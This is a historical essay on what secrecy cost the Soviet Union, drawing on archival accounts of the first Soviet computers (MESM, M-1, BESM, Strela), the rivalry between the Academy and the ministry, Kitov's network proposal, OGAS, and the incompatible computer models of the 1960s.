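A research institute was less closely tied to the KGB than a ministry was. Most of the staff at post-box G-4602 had no KGB-approved clearance, and an institute mainly produces designs and machines. Suppose paperwork takes 15 per cent of working time at an institute that builds computers. If a third of that paperwork serves secrecy, it takes 5 per cent of working time, and if a tenth does, it takes 1.5 per cent. Some of that time belongs to clerks who would not otherwise have been designing computers. On these numbers the paperwork alone would slow research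 only a little, and a country well ahead of its rival might accept that delay to keep its secrets. But engineers also lose time waiting for a typist or a permission, and the count of files does not measure that.

The best evidence about paperwork in research comes from Siddiqi, who studied everyday secrecy in offices and libraries. He calls the forms and the staff who handled them a "parasitic bureaucracy" because they depended on the secret work and had no other reason to exist. The 1948 Instruction came with nearly 30 pages of forms, including personal questionnaires, pledges of silence, registers of packages and encrypted telegrams, and logs of where each book or document was in the building.

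The institute G-4602 designed copying machines for the civilian economy, and only a small unit worked on defence contracts. Yet by 1987 it had four units to protect secrets: the guards, the first department, a group to stop foreign spies from listening in on telephone calls, and a bureau for classified communications equipment. Staff had to complete extra paperwork before they could contact a component supplier or attend a meeting.

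N. A. Kornev, who worked in a radio-engineering laboratory at a Leningrad university, remembered that before he could use a copier he had to fill in many forms to show that the papers contained no secrets. When desktop computers arrived in the 1980s, first departments went on sealing copiers and printers over public holidays but for a while ignored the computers, because they used no paper. Siddiqi does not estimate how many hours this took, but he shows that the burden reached laboratories whose work was mostly open, which cannot be learned from Harrison's count.

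### Fear and refusal

Some costs of secrecy left few or no files. Stalin initiated the secrecy law of June 1947. According to Harrison, he was targeting officials and researchers who seemed too willing to share information and scientific findings with former wartime allies. The law set long prison terms even for carelessness, and Harrison's evidence of its effects comes from the letters of labour-camp commandants, who could not do business without breaking it.

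Fear also made officials spend more time on ordinary mishaps. In February 1948 the new head of the Gulag secretariat reported a missing document, and the interior minister personally ordered a second search for it. Harrison does not estimate the total hours lost. Researchers were among Stalin's targets, so the law probably frightened them too, but these letters are about camps.

In August 1948 the Interior Ministry refused to tell the Finance Ministry how many prisoners it was funding. In earlier years, Harrison reports, the Interior Ministry had lent the figures to two or three trusted finance officials, who processed and returned them. Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's deputy, passed the dispute to two officials to resolve.

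The Interior Ministry now offered only financial summaries, so the finance officials could not work out the cost per prisoner. A hypothetical request for 600 million rubles could mean 200,000 prisoners at 3,000 rubles each or 150,000 at 4,000, and the officials could not tell whether the camps had become wasteful. A research ministry that withheld its staff numbers or test results would have been just as hard to check. A count of files understates the harm from this kind of secrecy, because refusing information takes less paper than sharing it.

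### Harrison's critics

Harrison brought this evidence together in his 2023 book *Secret Leviathan*. Åslund (2023) found no factual errors in it. Heinzen's *Conspiracies large and small* (2025) reviews it together with the historian Oleg Khlevniuk's book about Nikolai Pavlenko. In the last years of Stalin's rule, Pavlenko set up an illicit construction business by exploiting secrecy rules that stopped people from asking what an organisation did.

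Dmitry Fomin, an economist in Novosibirsk, is much more hostile. His 2024 critique mainly attacks Harrison's explanation of why the Soviet Union was so secretive, which Fomin thinks leaves out war. It does not discuss the 34 per cent or the secrecy tax. He divides Soviet history into an open period up to 1931, a closed one from 1932 to 1956, and a mixed one after that, with Japan's seizure of Manchuria as the turning point. Soviet military spending rose from 2.3 per cent of national output in 1930 to 8.2 per cent in 1932. Fomin argues that if secrecy had come from the Bolsheviks' habits as an underground party, it should have been worst in the 1920s, but the government published more statistics in that decade than it did later.

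Published statistics fit these dates, but the handling of secret papers fits them much less well. Harrison dates both the Politburo's first resolution on storing and sending secret documents and the first secret departments to 1922, ten years before Fomin's closed period. The Lithuanian files also show little relaxation after that period. They include about 11 files a year on the handling of secrets from 1940 to 1953 and about 12 a year from 1954 to 1982, although the earlier years include the German occupation, when Lithuania had little Soviet administration to produce them.

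Some of Harrison's own evidence supports Fomin. In 1927 the government began to make its defence factories secret, and it set up departments for war mobilisation at the same time. Preparation for war probably explains a good part of the system, but the system began before the threat Fomin has in mind.

Fomin also objects to Harrison's description of officials living in fear of prison for a lost paper. He says that losing secret documents became a crime only in November 1943, and that before then the party or the employer imposed the penalties. But the passage he quotes is about the late 1940s, when the threat of prison was real by either man's dating. If Fomin is right about 1943, the 1947 law changed less than Harrison suggests, though the commandants' letters are still good evidence that it frightened people.

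Fomin points out that democracies hide things too. During the Second World War, the British government closed a communist newspaper and classified an American report on the bad relations between miners and managers in Britain's coal industry. These are fair examples of a democracy using secrecy to avoid embarrassment, but we can learn little from them about its cost, because Fomin gives no figures for how much work secrecy made for British officials.

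Fomin's second article, *The history of secrecy in the context of wars* (2026), turns to the benefits of secrecy. He writes partly because he wants Russia to base its present information policy on Soviet experience. In the summer of 1943 German bombers wrecked two workshops at the Gorky car factory, the only ones in the country that pressed wheels and chassis for many kinds of military vehicle. Soviet industry restored its supply of wheels only in November, using American equipment. Fomin concludes that secrecy can hardly be excessive in wartime. Nobody knows in advance which facts an enemy will need, so he thinks it sensible to classify as many as possible.

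The raid shows that a leaked fact can do great damage. But a government doesn't know in advance which facts its own engineers will need either, and Fomin doesn't count what those engineers lose when the government classifies everything it can. The example is also weaker than it looks, because German intelligence planned its raids on Soviet factories with the help of plans that captured Soviet engineers and technicians drew from memory. Stricter control of documents would not have prevented that.

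## Archival case: the first Soviet computers, 1948–1955

The first Soviet computers left enough records to follow each project from start to finish, which is necessary to find out whether secrecy delayed a particular machine. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, reconstructed much of the computers' history from party and Academy archives in Moscow. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, printed further documents and collected the engineers' memories. Malinovsky had worked with Sergei Lebedev, one of the main designers, and plainly admired him, so his remarks about Lebedev's rivals need some caution.

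### Two small machines

Lebedev, an electrical engineer, began work on a digital computer in Kiev at the end of 1948. Soviet engineers could already read a fair amount about American and British machines. In 1949 a Soviet mathematics journal published a full outline, taken from open Western sources, of the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in its own memory. But Lebedev told a closed meeting in January 1951 that his information on 18 American machines read like advertising and did not explain how to build one.

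His computer, the MESM (Small Electronic Calculating Machine), had about 6,000 vacuum tubes, the glass valves that early computers used as switches. A team of 12 designers and 15 technicians finished it in December 1951. According to Gerovitch, it was the first working stored-program computer in continental Europe.

In Moscow, a team of nine in Isaak Bruk's laboratory at the Academy's Energy Institute built the M-1, a much smaller machine with 730 tubes. One of them later called the project semi-legal, more or less the hobby of the laboratory's head. People still dispute which computer came first. *The First Steps of Soviet Computer Science* (Prokhorov, 2014) counts four teams that started at almost the same time and ranks the M-1 first, though its builders had the fewest resources. *Automatic Digital Computer M-1 of the I.S. Brook Laboratory* (2011), by Alexandridi and Rogachov, who helped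 build the M-1, says it was the only computer in the USSR for a year and a half. Lebedev's notes record a real calculation on the MESM in December 1951, so that claim can be true only of the Russian republic.

Bruk kept his distance from the secret system. He hired talented graduates whom the vetting rules barred from classified work, and he did not want staff with spotless files, who could have restricted him. This openness may have helped him finish the M-1, but the machine was also much easier to finish than the MESM, with about an eighth of the tubes and a speed of only 15 to 20 instructions a second.

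Bruk's hiring is better evidence about vetting. The M-1's chief designer, Nikolai Matiukhin, had an excellent diploma but could not get into graduate school because his father had been declared an "enemy of the people". Soviet computing might have lost him if Bruk had not wanted him. The bar did not last. The M-1's first users were mathematicians from the nuclear weapons programme, and in 1957 Matiukhin joined a secret air-defence project. Bashir Rameev, who designed a computer on paper with Bruk in 1948, had a similar mark against him in his file. He got a post in a secret design bureau after a minister, Petr Parshin, took personal responsibility for him in writing. Powerful people could evidently get round the vetting for someone they needed, though there is no way of knowing how many others had no such patron.

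The secret programme also helped the M-1. When the laboratory ran out of good tubes, it sent an engineer, Alexander Zalkind, to choose some at a factory in Leningrad, where the senior engineer threw him out. Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician in the nuclear programme who needed the M-1's results, had given him a telephone number and a password, the name of a flower. Two days after Zalkind rang the number, the factory let him take 300 tubes.

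### Who knew about Kiev

In September 1949 the Academy's new computing institute in Moscow told six of its staff to develop the basic circuits for a digital computer. One of them, Petr Golovistikov, remembered demonstrating these circuits in January 1950 to two visitors, who turned out to be Lebedev and the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentiev. Golovistikov had known about the work in Bruk's laboratory and at the ministry's design bureau, but was astonished to learn that Lebedev's group in Kiev was already well advanced. Lebedev's notes show that his group had designed its own versions of some of the same circuits that spring and summer.

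The Moscow engineers therefore repeated work without knowing it. Such duplication is a loss according to theory, but in this case the loss was small. Six people spent about five months on the work, or two and a half person-years, and part of that was useful training, since Golovistikov went on to design the arithmetic unit of Lebedev's next computer. Malinovsky also writes that the Moscow institute's director did not know about the secret work in Kiev when he took office in July 1948, although by Lebedev's own account that work began only in the autumn.

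Senior people knew much more than Golovistikov did. At the closed meeting of January 1951, whose minutes are marked top secret, someone asked Lebedev who else in the country was building computers. He named the other teams and knew that the ministry's bureau had started with mechanical relays and then changed to electronics. Need-to-know rules seem to have affected working engineers more than directors, who sat on the same commissions.

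### The BESM against the Strela

The Soviet leadership gave digital computers serious support once it saw their military value. Lavrentiev, who worked on the mathematics of explosions and had sponsored Lebedev's project, reportedly wrote to Stalin about computers. In January 1950 the government issued a secret decree that started work on two large machines. The Academy's Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology was to build one, which became the BESM, or Large (High-Speed) Electronic Calculating Machine. The Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction, under Parshin, was to build the other, the Strela ("Arrow"), at its Special Design Bureau No. 245 (SKB-245). Whichever computer was finished first would go into serial production. In March Lavrentiev became director of the Academy institute and brought in Lebedev to design the BESM.

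The government therefore gave two teams the same job, much as it gave rival aircraft bureaus similar specifications. Ichikawa (2006), in *Strela-1, the First Soviet Computer*, finds a conflict of interests behind the contest, between the ministry's mechanical engineers, who had made artillery instruments, and the mathematicians who backed the Academy, who were largely tied to the nuclear programme.

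At first the two teams planned to use different technologies, which would have reduced the risk of both failing. The ministry intended to build its computer from magnetic elements that Lev Gutenmakher was developing, but SKB-245 switched to vacuum tubes when Rameev arrived with a design based on them. According to Inventing Europe's *Computer secrets leaked via the... radio?*, Rameev had first heard of the American computer ENIAC in 1947 while listening illegally to the BBC. The switch was probably wise, because Gutenmakher carried on alone and Malinovsky, who saw his machine in about 1954, found it slow and unreliable. But it meant that both large computers relied on vacuum tubes.

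In April 1951 a state commission reviewed the designs of the Strela and the BESM. The BESM was meant to run at 8,000 to 10,000 operations a second. Yuri Bazilevsky, the Strela's chief designer, argued that nobody needed it because his machine, at 2,000 operations a second, could solve all the mathematical problems in the Soviet Union in four months. Lebedev replied that a computer that slow would not be able to finish a problem between errors. The commission let both projects continue.

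The BESM's speed depended on its memory. Lebedev wanted storage tubes, which look like small television screens and hold each digit as a spot of electric charge that the computer can read immediately. The ministry controlled the supply and reserved it for the Strela. Lebedev had to use mercury-filled pipes instead, in which digits travel as pulses of sound and the computer has to wait for the right pulse. He needed 70 pipes, each nearly a metre long, and spent almost all his time beside them for two months. The BESM was no faster than the Strela when a state commission accepted it in April 1953.

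| Computer | Builder | In use from | Operations per second | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESM | Lebedev's group, Kiev | December 1951 | Up to 100 | 1 |
| M-1 | Bruk's laboratory, Moscow | Early 1952 | 15–20 | 1 |
| Strela | SKB-245 | 1953 | 2,000 | 7 |
| BESM | Academy institute, Moscow | 1953 | About 2,000, then 8,000 from early 1955 | 1 |

The ministry's Strela won the competition with the BESM. The ministry's factory had made seven Strelas by 1956, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Strela Computer*, and the designers received state prizes. Evgenia Semyenova, an engineer on the project, thought the Strela won because it was cheaper and readier for the factory. The Academy then had a commission compare the two computers, and the commission decided that the BESM had better prospects. The institute did not get its storage tubes until around the end of 1954, when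 the BESM's speed rose to about 8,000 operations a second. A revised version, the BESM-2, went into production in 1958, after production of the Strela had ended. Seven institutions used the Strela for urgent work, so Ichikawa is a little harsh in calling it "a political success but a technological failure".

For about 20 months, the best Soviet computer ran at roughly a quarter of the speed its designer had planned. The ministry caused this delay, the largest measurable one in the story, by withholding parts, which did not require classifying anything.

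### Inside the design bureau

Semyenova, who designed the Strela's multiplication and division unit at SKB-245, remembered that departments there had numbers instead of names. The first department issued the engineers' sewn, numbered and sealed notebooks every morning and collected them at night. If she forgot to hand in even a scrap of paper, she faced a reprimand and an inquiry in front of the whole laboratory. A soldier at the door let nobody out during working hours without a signed form, even for an emergency at home.

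But the bureau was also fast. By Semyenova's account, the team started in about March 1950, sent its drawings to the factory at the end of 1951 and had the first machines ready for adjustment before the end of 1952. Lebedev had told his colleagues that such a project took five to ten years abroad. The heavy security certainly wasted some of the engineers' time and may have delayed them, but it did not stop a motivated team from building a new kind of machine in under three years.

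Two things made the rules less restrictive in practice. Semyenova had friends in the department that built analogue computers, so she always knew what was going on there. Her managers also had many American magazines with articles about computers, which the engineers spent their first months reading.

Learning about the rival team was harder. When Bazilevsky visited Kiev, Lebedev explained the MESM to him in detail. Lebedev also helped SKB-245 get a magnetic-tape store from a physics institute. When he went to see the Strela in return, the staff showed it to him "packed in boxes, ready to be shipped out," a former member of the bureau recalled. In 1955 an engineer at the Academy institute, referring to the research at SKB-245, complained, "We know more about foreign scientific research than about the domestic one."

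The engineer's remark shows that the two teams were not sharing their results, which would have mattered most for the next generation of machines. It closely fits the view that secrecy held back Soviet computing, but it is a single remark by a member of the losing team, who had unusually good access to foreign research. By 1955 both computers were finished, and he does not mention any circuit that his colleagues designed twice or any mistake they could have avoided.

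A better-documented case of harm took place inside a single institute. In the summer of 1953, Tatiana Bazhenova's group at the Energy Institute was calculating how hot air behaves around a rocket, to design protective shells for missile hulls. The group had to solve 13 differential equations over and over, and finish by December. Two technicians could not keep up, so the group sent the job to a factory where young women worked with hand calculators, but that was also too slow. Bazhenova knew that Bruk's laboratory next door had some kind of secret machine, but she didn't know what it did.

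Then friends from that laboratory gave her ski grease for her birthday, wrapped in paper tape covered with rows of numbers. She guessed that the tape came from a computer. It was the M-2, Bruk's second machine, which had no orders yet. Her friends ran the calculation on it while Bruk was on holiday, and he found out 15 years later.

Bazhenova's group was doing military work in the same institute, on a problem ideally suited to the machine, yet it took several months and a birthday present to bring the group and the machine together. The BESM was booked far ahead, so she had no easy alternative. She told the story long afterwards, and it is probably embellished. But unlike most complaints about Soviet secrecy, it includes a named group, a task, a deadline and an idle computer nearby. It also shows that people got round the rules by making friends and not asking permission.

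### Keeping a known subject secret

In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed a department of computing devices at the Moscow Mechanical Institute, submitted the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. He had used only material from open Soviet and foreign publications and had left out the designs and specifications of Soviet devices. Glavlit, the censorship agency, refused to pass it, although the proofs were ready. Maiorov thought the censors were frightened because the authorities had recently confiscated another book on a similar subject.

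After two years he appealed to the party's Central Committee, which consulted Parshin's ministry. The ministry would agree only to a classified book from the military publishing house, and the party accepted this. Classification kept the book from every Soviet student without a clearance, but it could not have hidden anything from foreigners, who had published much of the material themselves. These students had no substitute until 1952, when a journal on rocket technology printed a translation of a Swiss survey of computers. Moscow State University based its first programming course on the translation.

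In August 1951 the newspaper *Izvestiya* printed an article about Soviet computing. Lavrentiev complained to the Central Committee that a qualified foreign reader would conclude from it that the country was about ten years behind the United States. Parshin complained to Glavlit that the same article revealed too much. He asked that nothing about calculating machines appear in newspapers, on radio or television, or in cinemas without the ministry's knowledge, and his request was granted.

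Lavrentiev called the impression the article gave "wrong". Yet in September 1950 he had told his staff that Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind American computing, which is roughly what *Izvestiya*'s readers would have concluded. He wanted better publicity, which is not the same as openness. Parshin's objection was not absurd, since a country behind in a military technology may have good reason to hide it.

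The Academy tried again after Stalin's death. In July 1954 it declassified the BESM's existence and basic specifications, hoping to show that the machine was better than the Strela, and let a delegation from India see it. The Academy also asked the Central Committee for permission to announce the computer in the press. The party again asked the ministry, which replied that only a special state commission could declassify the machine, and the party put off the announcement.

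That December, Dmitrii Panov, the Academy institute's deputy director, sent the Central Committee a classified report arguing that the existence of Soviet computers should not be secret. He compared the policy to claiming that the country had no railways or electricity. "No one anywhere would believe that we have no such machines," he wrote. He added that secrecy helped foreign spies, because allied socialist countries that wanted computers would have to ask the West for help and let Western specialists into their institutes.

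Panov worked for the side that wanted publicity, and his point about spies looks like an attempt to frighten officials with their own favourite argument. But he was right that there was little to protect, since rivals can guess that a technically advanced country has computers. The policy he attacked hid the existence of computers along with details that may be worth hiding, such as the speed of a particular machine or what it is calculating.

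His report had little effect. The authorities kept silent until October 1955, when a Soviet delegation announced at a computing conference in Darmstadt, West Germany, that the Soviet Union had built high-speed digital computers. The delegation gave some specifications of the BESM and of the Ural, a newer machine from SKB-245. The Soviet press carried the news only later, so for a while a West German engineer could know more about the BESM than a Soviet chemist who might have wanted to use it.

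Foreign research was much easier to get. Gerovitch found that most of the major Western works on computing appeared in Russian within two years. Translators added prefaces condemning the authors' ideological errors and cut comparisons between machines and people, because the press was then attacking cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Panov edited one of these translations. Spies supplied more research. One Soviet intelligence officer said he obtained over 20,000 pages of secret American documents on radar, computers and other electronics between 1942 and 1946. Secrecy therefore mostly kept Soviet designers from learning from one another, rather than cutting them off from their field.

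The BESM suggests that this loss was not crippling. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *General Purpose Electronic Digital Computer BESM-1* calls it the fastest computer in Europe at the time, and Malinovsky says it still matched the best American machines two years after it got its storage tubes. Both sources are partial to Soviet computing, but the BESM was undoubtedly a strong machine. A bigger problem was how few computers the Soviet Union had. In a secret report of 1952, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh counted three large digital computers under construction there. The United States had 11 in operation and 10 more on the way.

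### Who got the computer time

The only nominally civilian computing facility of the 1950s was the Academy's Computation Centre, which the government created in February 1955 with one Strela and the BESM. Computers were so scarce that the Academy set up a commission that September to settle disputes over time on its machines. The commission recommended that at least 20 per cent of the time go to unclassified science, but its members were all leading defence researchers, and they often quietly divided the hours among themselves.

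Georgii Grechko, who later became a cosmonaut, worked on the BESM in the mid-1950s. He recalled that nuclear weapons researchers used it during the day and rocket designers at night, with perhaps five minutes left for the astronomers and half an hour for the chemical industry. If he meant each day, and the machine ran round the clock, civilian science got 35 minutes, or about 2.4 per cent of the time. The commission had recommended a fifth, which would have been nearly five hours. Grechko was speaking decades later and was not trying to be exact, but even three times his figure would be far less than the commission recommended.

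The defence researchers did not have enough computer time either. In December 1955 Keldysh, whose institute did calculations for the bomb and the missiles, protested that his 140 hours for the month were "clearly insufficient" and asked for at least 50 hours a week, or about 220 a month. Eventually the weekly timetable went to the head of the government, Nikolai Bulganin, for approval. The smaller machines did some civilian work when the state cared enough about it. The MESM was used to help plan the long power line from Kuibyshev to Moscow, and the M-2 was used to check the stability of dams.

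Gerovitch argues that official silence about computers and clearance requirements kept civilian users away from them even more effectively than the shortage of machine time did. That is hard to accept for the machines that existed. Even if every chemist in the country had known about the BESM and held a clearance, Keldysh would still have wanted the machine time and got it. An open country with the same military priorities would have allocated machine time in much the same way.

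Secrecy could have done its damage earlier, by keeping the number of computers small. A laboratory that does not know computers exist will not ask for one, and planners who receive few requests will order few machines. Bazhenova's group, for example, turned to a factory full of hand calculators, so nobody could see its demand for a computer. This seems to me a plausible explanation for why seven Strelas looked like enough, but vacuum tubes were also scarce, and we would need the planners' own files to know how much the missing requests mattered.

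### Secrecy as a weapon

Gerovitch suggests that the ministry may have used classification as a pretext for hiding technical details from the Academy. He cites no document in which an official admits this, but the circumstances support him. The ministry had its own computer to promote, it objected whenever the Academy sought publicity, and it was just as uncooperative over storage tubes, where it could not claim to be guarding a secret.

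Rivalry explains the textbook's delay less well. Glavlit first held the book up in 1949, before the decree of January 1950 had set the two teams against each other, and Maiorov belonged to neither team. The censors seem simply to have been afraid of approving something they should not. The ministry's later insistence on a classified edition could have come from rivalry, habit or sincere caution. Most likely all three motives were present in the system, and an official could act without knowing which one was influencing him.

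If the pretext theory is right, rivalry as well as secrecy kept the two teams from sharing their work. The ministry wanted to beat the Academy and would have had reasons to keep its designs to itself even without secrecy laws, as competing private firms do.

Classification still let the ministry do what an ordinary competitor normally cannot, such as stop a rival from advertising or have a professor's textbook locked away. It could do both because the Communist Party asked its opinion on what should be secret and followed it in the cases of the textbook, the newspapers and the BESM. A neutral judge applying the same law might well have let Maiorov's book through. Some of the harm came from letting a ministry with a stake in the outcome decide, which a government can avoid without giving up secrecy.

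The next computer, the M-20, offers a rough test. Lebedev began designing it soon after the contest and obtained a government resolution that ordered SKB-245 to work with his institute. The institute designed the machine, and the bureau prepared the drawings and built the experimental model. The secrecy system was still in place, and the first M-20s went only to organisations working on the most critical projects. Yet the two former rivals shared a design and produced a computer that ran at 20,000 operations a second, more than twice as fast as the BESM. Malinovsky reports that some of the bureau's technicians still spread rumours that the circuits from Lebedev's institute were no good.

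## Archival case: computer networks and incompatible machines after 1955

The government got the M-20 computer built by ordering two rivals to work together. In 1959 an army colonel, Anatolii Kitov, proposed a network through which the whole country would share its computers. The leadership rejected his proposal, and a larger plan that followed also achieved little. Soviet factories built many computers that could not run one another's programs, until the government decided to copy an American design. Throughout this period, ministries and factories withheld information, sometimes because secrecy rules required it and sometimes to protect their own power.

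### The colonel's network

Kitov was deputy head of Computing Centre No. 1 of the Ministry of Defence, which he had founded in 1954. On 7 January 1959 he wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposing to use computers to help run the economy and gradually link them into a national network. According to *They Were First* (Kitova and Kitov, 2019), Khrushchev passed the letter to Leonid Brezhnev, who set up a commission under Admiral Aksel Berg. The commission approved all the proposals, and the leadership accepted nearly all of them, but not the network.

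Vladimir Kitov, who co-wrote this account, is the colonel's son and admires him, but he quotes the letter at length. In one passage, which does not mention secrecy, the colonel predicted resistance because automation would eliminate officials' jobs. He wrote that the work was doomed if institutions could decide for themselves whether to automate, so he asked for a central body with the power to overrule them.

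That autumn Kitov sent Khrushchev a second proposal, which was about 200 pages long and known as the Red Book. The network's centres would do economic calculations in peacetime and switch to military work in a war, which would be cheaper than building two networks. Kitov also sharply criticised the Ministry of Defence for being slow to adopt computers. The party's Central Committee sent the proposal to the ministry for review.

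Vladimir Isaev, an engineer who worked for Kitov, attended the hearings and described them in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*. The ministry appointed about 30 generals and officers, under a famous marshal who never came. They decided that Kitov was pursuing his own career, had disgraced the ministry's leaders and had left the party's leading role out of his plan. The party expelled him, and he lost his post.

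Secrecy affected the hearings because nobody was allowed to read the report. Members of the commission read out fragments and attacked them. But Isaev also recalls that about two thirds of the speakers supported Kitov's main ideas in principle, and that the leadership had decided the outcome long before. If he is right, letting everyone read the report would have made the hearings fairer without changing the result. Isaev was devoted to Kitov and wrote decades later, so his account is probably kinder to Kitov than the ministry's would be.

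The military also had a less personal objection. In a talk for Serious Science, a website of academic lectures, Gerovitch said the military did not want to combine military and civilian functions at its facilities. This could have been a sincere worry about security, since civilian planners would have brought their own staff and data into facilities that did missile calculations.

A later exchange suggests that money mattered more than secrecy. In the mid-1960s, economists at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow asked the Ministry of Defence to open the network it was building to civilian use. The ministry replied that the military was getting all the money it asked for and the economists were getting none. "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money," it told them. The institute's director, Nikolai Fedorenko, recorded the reply in his memoirs, which Gerovitch quotes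 in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). The ministry could easily have cited military secrecy, which the economists could hardly have challenged, so the financial reason was probably the real one.

The request also shows that the economists knew about the military network. The historian Benjamin Peters, who wrote *How Not to Network a Nation*, points out in the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) that the Soviet Union had working military networks throughout this period. Secrecy may have kept civilians from learning how these worked. But Fedorenko's institute didn't get its first computer, a slow and unreliable Ural-14B, until 1967, and had to install it in a local high school because the institute had no building of its own. Its first "network" linked this machine to a better one in Leningrad, so even with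 the military's techniques, its engineers would have had only two computers to connect.

### Glushkov and OGAS

In 1962 Alexei Kosygin, a deputy head of the government, asked Viktor Glushkov to design a national system for collecting and processing economic information. Glushkov directed a large computing institute in Kiev, which became the Institute of Cybernetics that year. The project later became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. Glushkov studied how about a thousand factories, railways, mines and government offices worked.

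In September 1964 Glushkov and 23 other specialists, including Kitov, proposed about 100 main computing centres in the large industrial cities, linked to one another by broadband lines, and about 20,000 smaller centres to process data locally. The next month Khrushchev lost power, and the new leaders reorganised the management of the economy. Kitova and Kitov write that nobody ever presented the draft to the top of the government.

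Glushkov kept campaigning for OGAS, and in 1971 a party congress endorsed it as a goal. Later congresses postponed the national system until separate systems had been built in the Soviet republics and could be joined together.

Gerovitch, who examined the failure in *InterNyet* (2008), mainly blames the bureaucracy. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), he compares the industrial ministries to fiefdoms that did not want to share information or decision-making power. Each built its own information system, incompatible with the others. Managers also sent their superiors overly favorable figures, which a national network with accurate data could have exposed. In *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (2009), Peters likewise partly blames unregulated competition between agencies and their fights over resources.

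The ministries practiced this departmental secrecy for advantage rather than security. Gerovitch mentions secrecy restrictions only in passing, as one of the things that slowed the flow of economic data. The ministries would have had the same reasons to resist OGAS even if the data had been unclassified.

It is also doubtful whether OGAS would have worked. Lithuania had only nine computers in 1968, and organisations that had one rarely let outsiders use it. Gerovitch calls the Soviet plans utopian and contrasts them with the ARPANET, the American network that grew into the internet, which began with the modest aim of letting research groups share computers. The American groups had also built incompatible systems, though the same government agency funded them all, and the agency then paid to connect these systems. The groups' work was much more open than Soviet military computing, so incompatibility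 can arise without heavy secrecy.

Soviet enthusiasts wrote openly about their country's plans, and the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) mistook them for government policy. In October 1962 an adviser to President Kennedy warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". In 1966 the CIA counted 350 computer centres that might become parts of a national network, though most had a single machine and no connection to any other. Secrecy about the true state of Soviet computing probably made it easier to mistake the plans for policy, and so may have spurred the Americans on. However, the experts Kennedy's science adviser consulted were not impressed by the threat, and it is unclear how much the scare added to American research budgets.

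Kitov made a last attempt in October 1985, writing to Mikhail Gorbachev to complain that factories and ministries had spent two decades building separate systems without effective coordination. By then, according to Kitova and Kitov, he believed that OGAS could succeed only if the Ministry of Defence and the KGB took part, and if civilian agencies worked under wartime conditions, as they had for the atomic bomb and the space rockets. The military had treated him badly, but he still thought that only its methods could make the ministries cooperate. According to *Anatoly Kitov* (Kitov, Shilov and Silantiev, 2015), the Central Committee replied by telephone that the party had more important tasks.

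In 1986 the government set up a state committee for computing, 27 years after Kitov had asked for something similar. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) reports that its chairman told the newspaper *Pravda* that the committee's chief task was to unify the ministries' efforts.

### Military and civilian computers

According to Barskiy and Revich in *Computing and Programming at Central Research Institute 45 of the Ministry of Defence*, the builders of missile and air defences were the main customers for fast Soviet computers from the late 1950s. Lebedev's institute worked for both sides. Its M-40, built for missile defence, ran at 40,000 operations a second, twice the speed of the general-purpose M-20. The government later transferred the institute from the Academy of Sciences to the radio industry ministry, which made much of the country's military electronics.

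In 1959, Kitov's centre built an even faster machine, the M-100, to process signals from air-defence radars. According to Isaev, whose laboratory developed its memory, the M-100 reached 100,000 operations a second.

Two ideas made this speed possible. The M-100 worked on several instructions at once, each at a different stage, as a laundry can wash one load while it dries another. It also had two memories, a large one and another a tenth of the size that was fast enough to keep up with the arithmetic unit. Both ideas could have sped up a computer that forecast the weather or calculated wages. If secrecy kept these ideas from civilian designers, the loss could have been considerable.

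It is hard to tell how far the ideas spread. Kitov applied for a patent on the first idea in June 1958, but his team did not bother to patent the memory. Isaev remembers constant visitors from other research institutes and defence factories, and says that many of the team's solutions were later used in other computers, including some outside the military, but he does not name the computers. Malinovsky might have traced such links earlier, but he explains in his book's introduction that he could not write about many secret projects until the early 1990s.

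The M-100 was little used even within the military. A commission recommended it for production, but the Ministry of Defence was then closing the workshops at its research institutes, and Kitov was in disgrace. The only M-100 went to a military college near Kiev, where it was used to train officers. The air-defence forces were allowed to know about the machine and had a use for it, so secrecy does not explain why they never got it.

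Comparing speeds also overstates what civilians were missing. A computer built for one kind of calculation can do it very fast and still be poorly suited to other work, so a chemist with an M-40 would not necessarily have finished twice as quickly as one with an M-20.

General knowledge about computers became much easier to get during the 1950s. In 1952 the materials for Lebedev's course on digital computers were secret, and Isaev was one of 20 students who had special permission to take it. In February 1956 Kitov published a book, *Electronic Digital Machines*. Glushkov, who had just finished a doctorate in pure mathematics, later said he learned from it how computers worked and what they could do. In August 1956 he took charge of a computing laboratory in Kiev, which grew into an institute of more than 5,000 people.

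Glushkov was a reader no one had foreseen, so secret reports would not have reached him. But from then on, the Soviet government published textbooks while keeping its radar computers classified.

Kitov had also run into censorship that was ideological rather than meant to protect a secret. In the early 1950s he was the military's representative at SKB-245, the bureau that built the Strela, and a friend of its managers. Even so, he needed a marshal to sign a request before he could get Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* from the bureau's secret library, although anyone in the United States could buy the book.

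Isaev met Kitov again in 1985. For 20 years both had worked on computers for economic management, especially in the military industry, without meeting. Isaev had heard of Kitov only through his publications, which came out almost every year. The story suggests how isolated specialists in one field could be, and how much a published book could make up for that isolation. However, Isaev does not mention any work that the two duplicated.

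### A dozen kinds of computer

By the late 1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and their parts, and more than 30 factories were making them. Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, a designer from Minsk, gives these figures in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. He lists 13 models that were in production or close to it. A few were related, such as the Ural-11 and Ural-14, but the industry had no common standards for hardware or software.

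Even the way computers stored letters differed. A computer represents each letter as a group of bits, or zeros and ones. The Minsk-32 used groups of seven bits, the BESM-6 groups of six and the American IBM machines groups of eight. If a seven-bit machine stores two letters as 1000001 and 1000010, a six-bit machine reading the same 14 bits divides them into 100000 and 110000, which are the wrong letters, with 10 left over.

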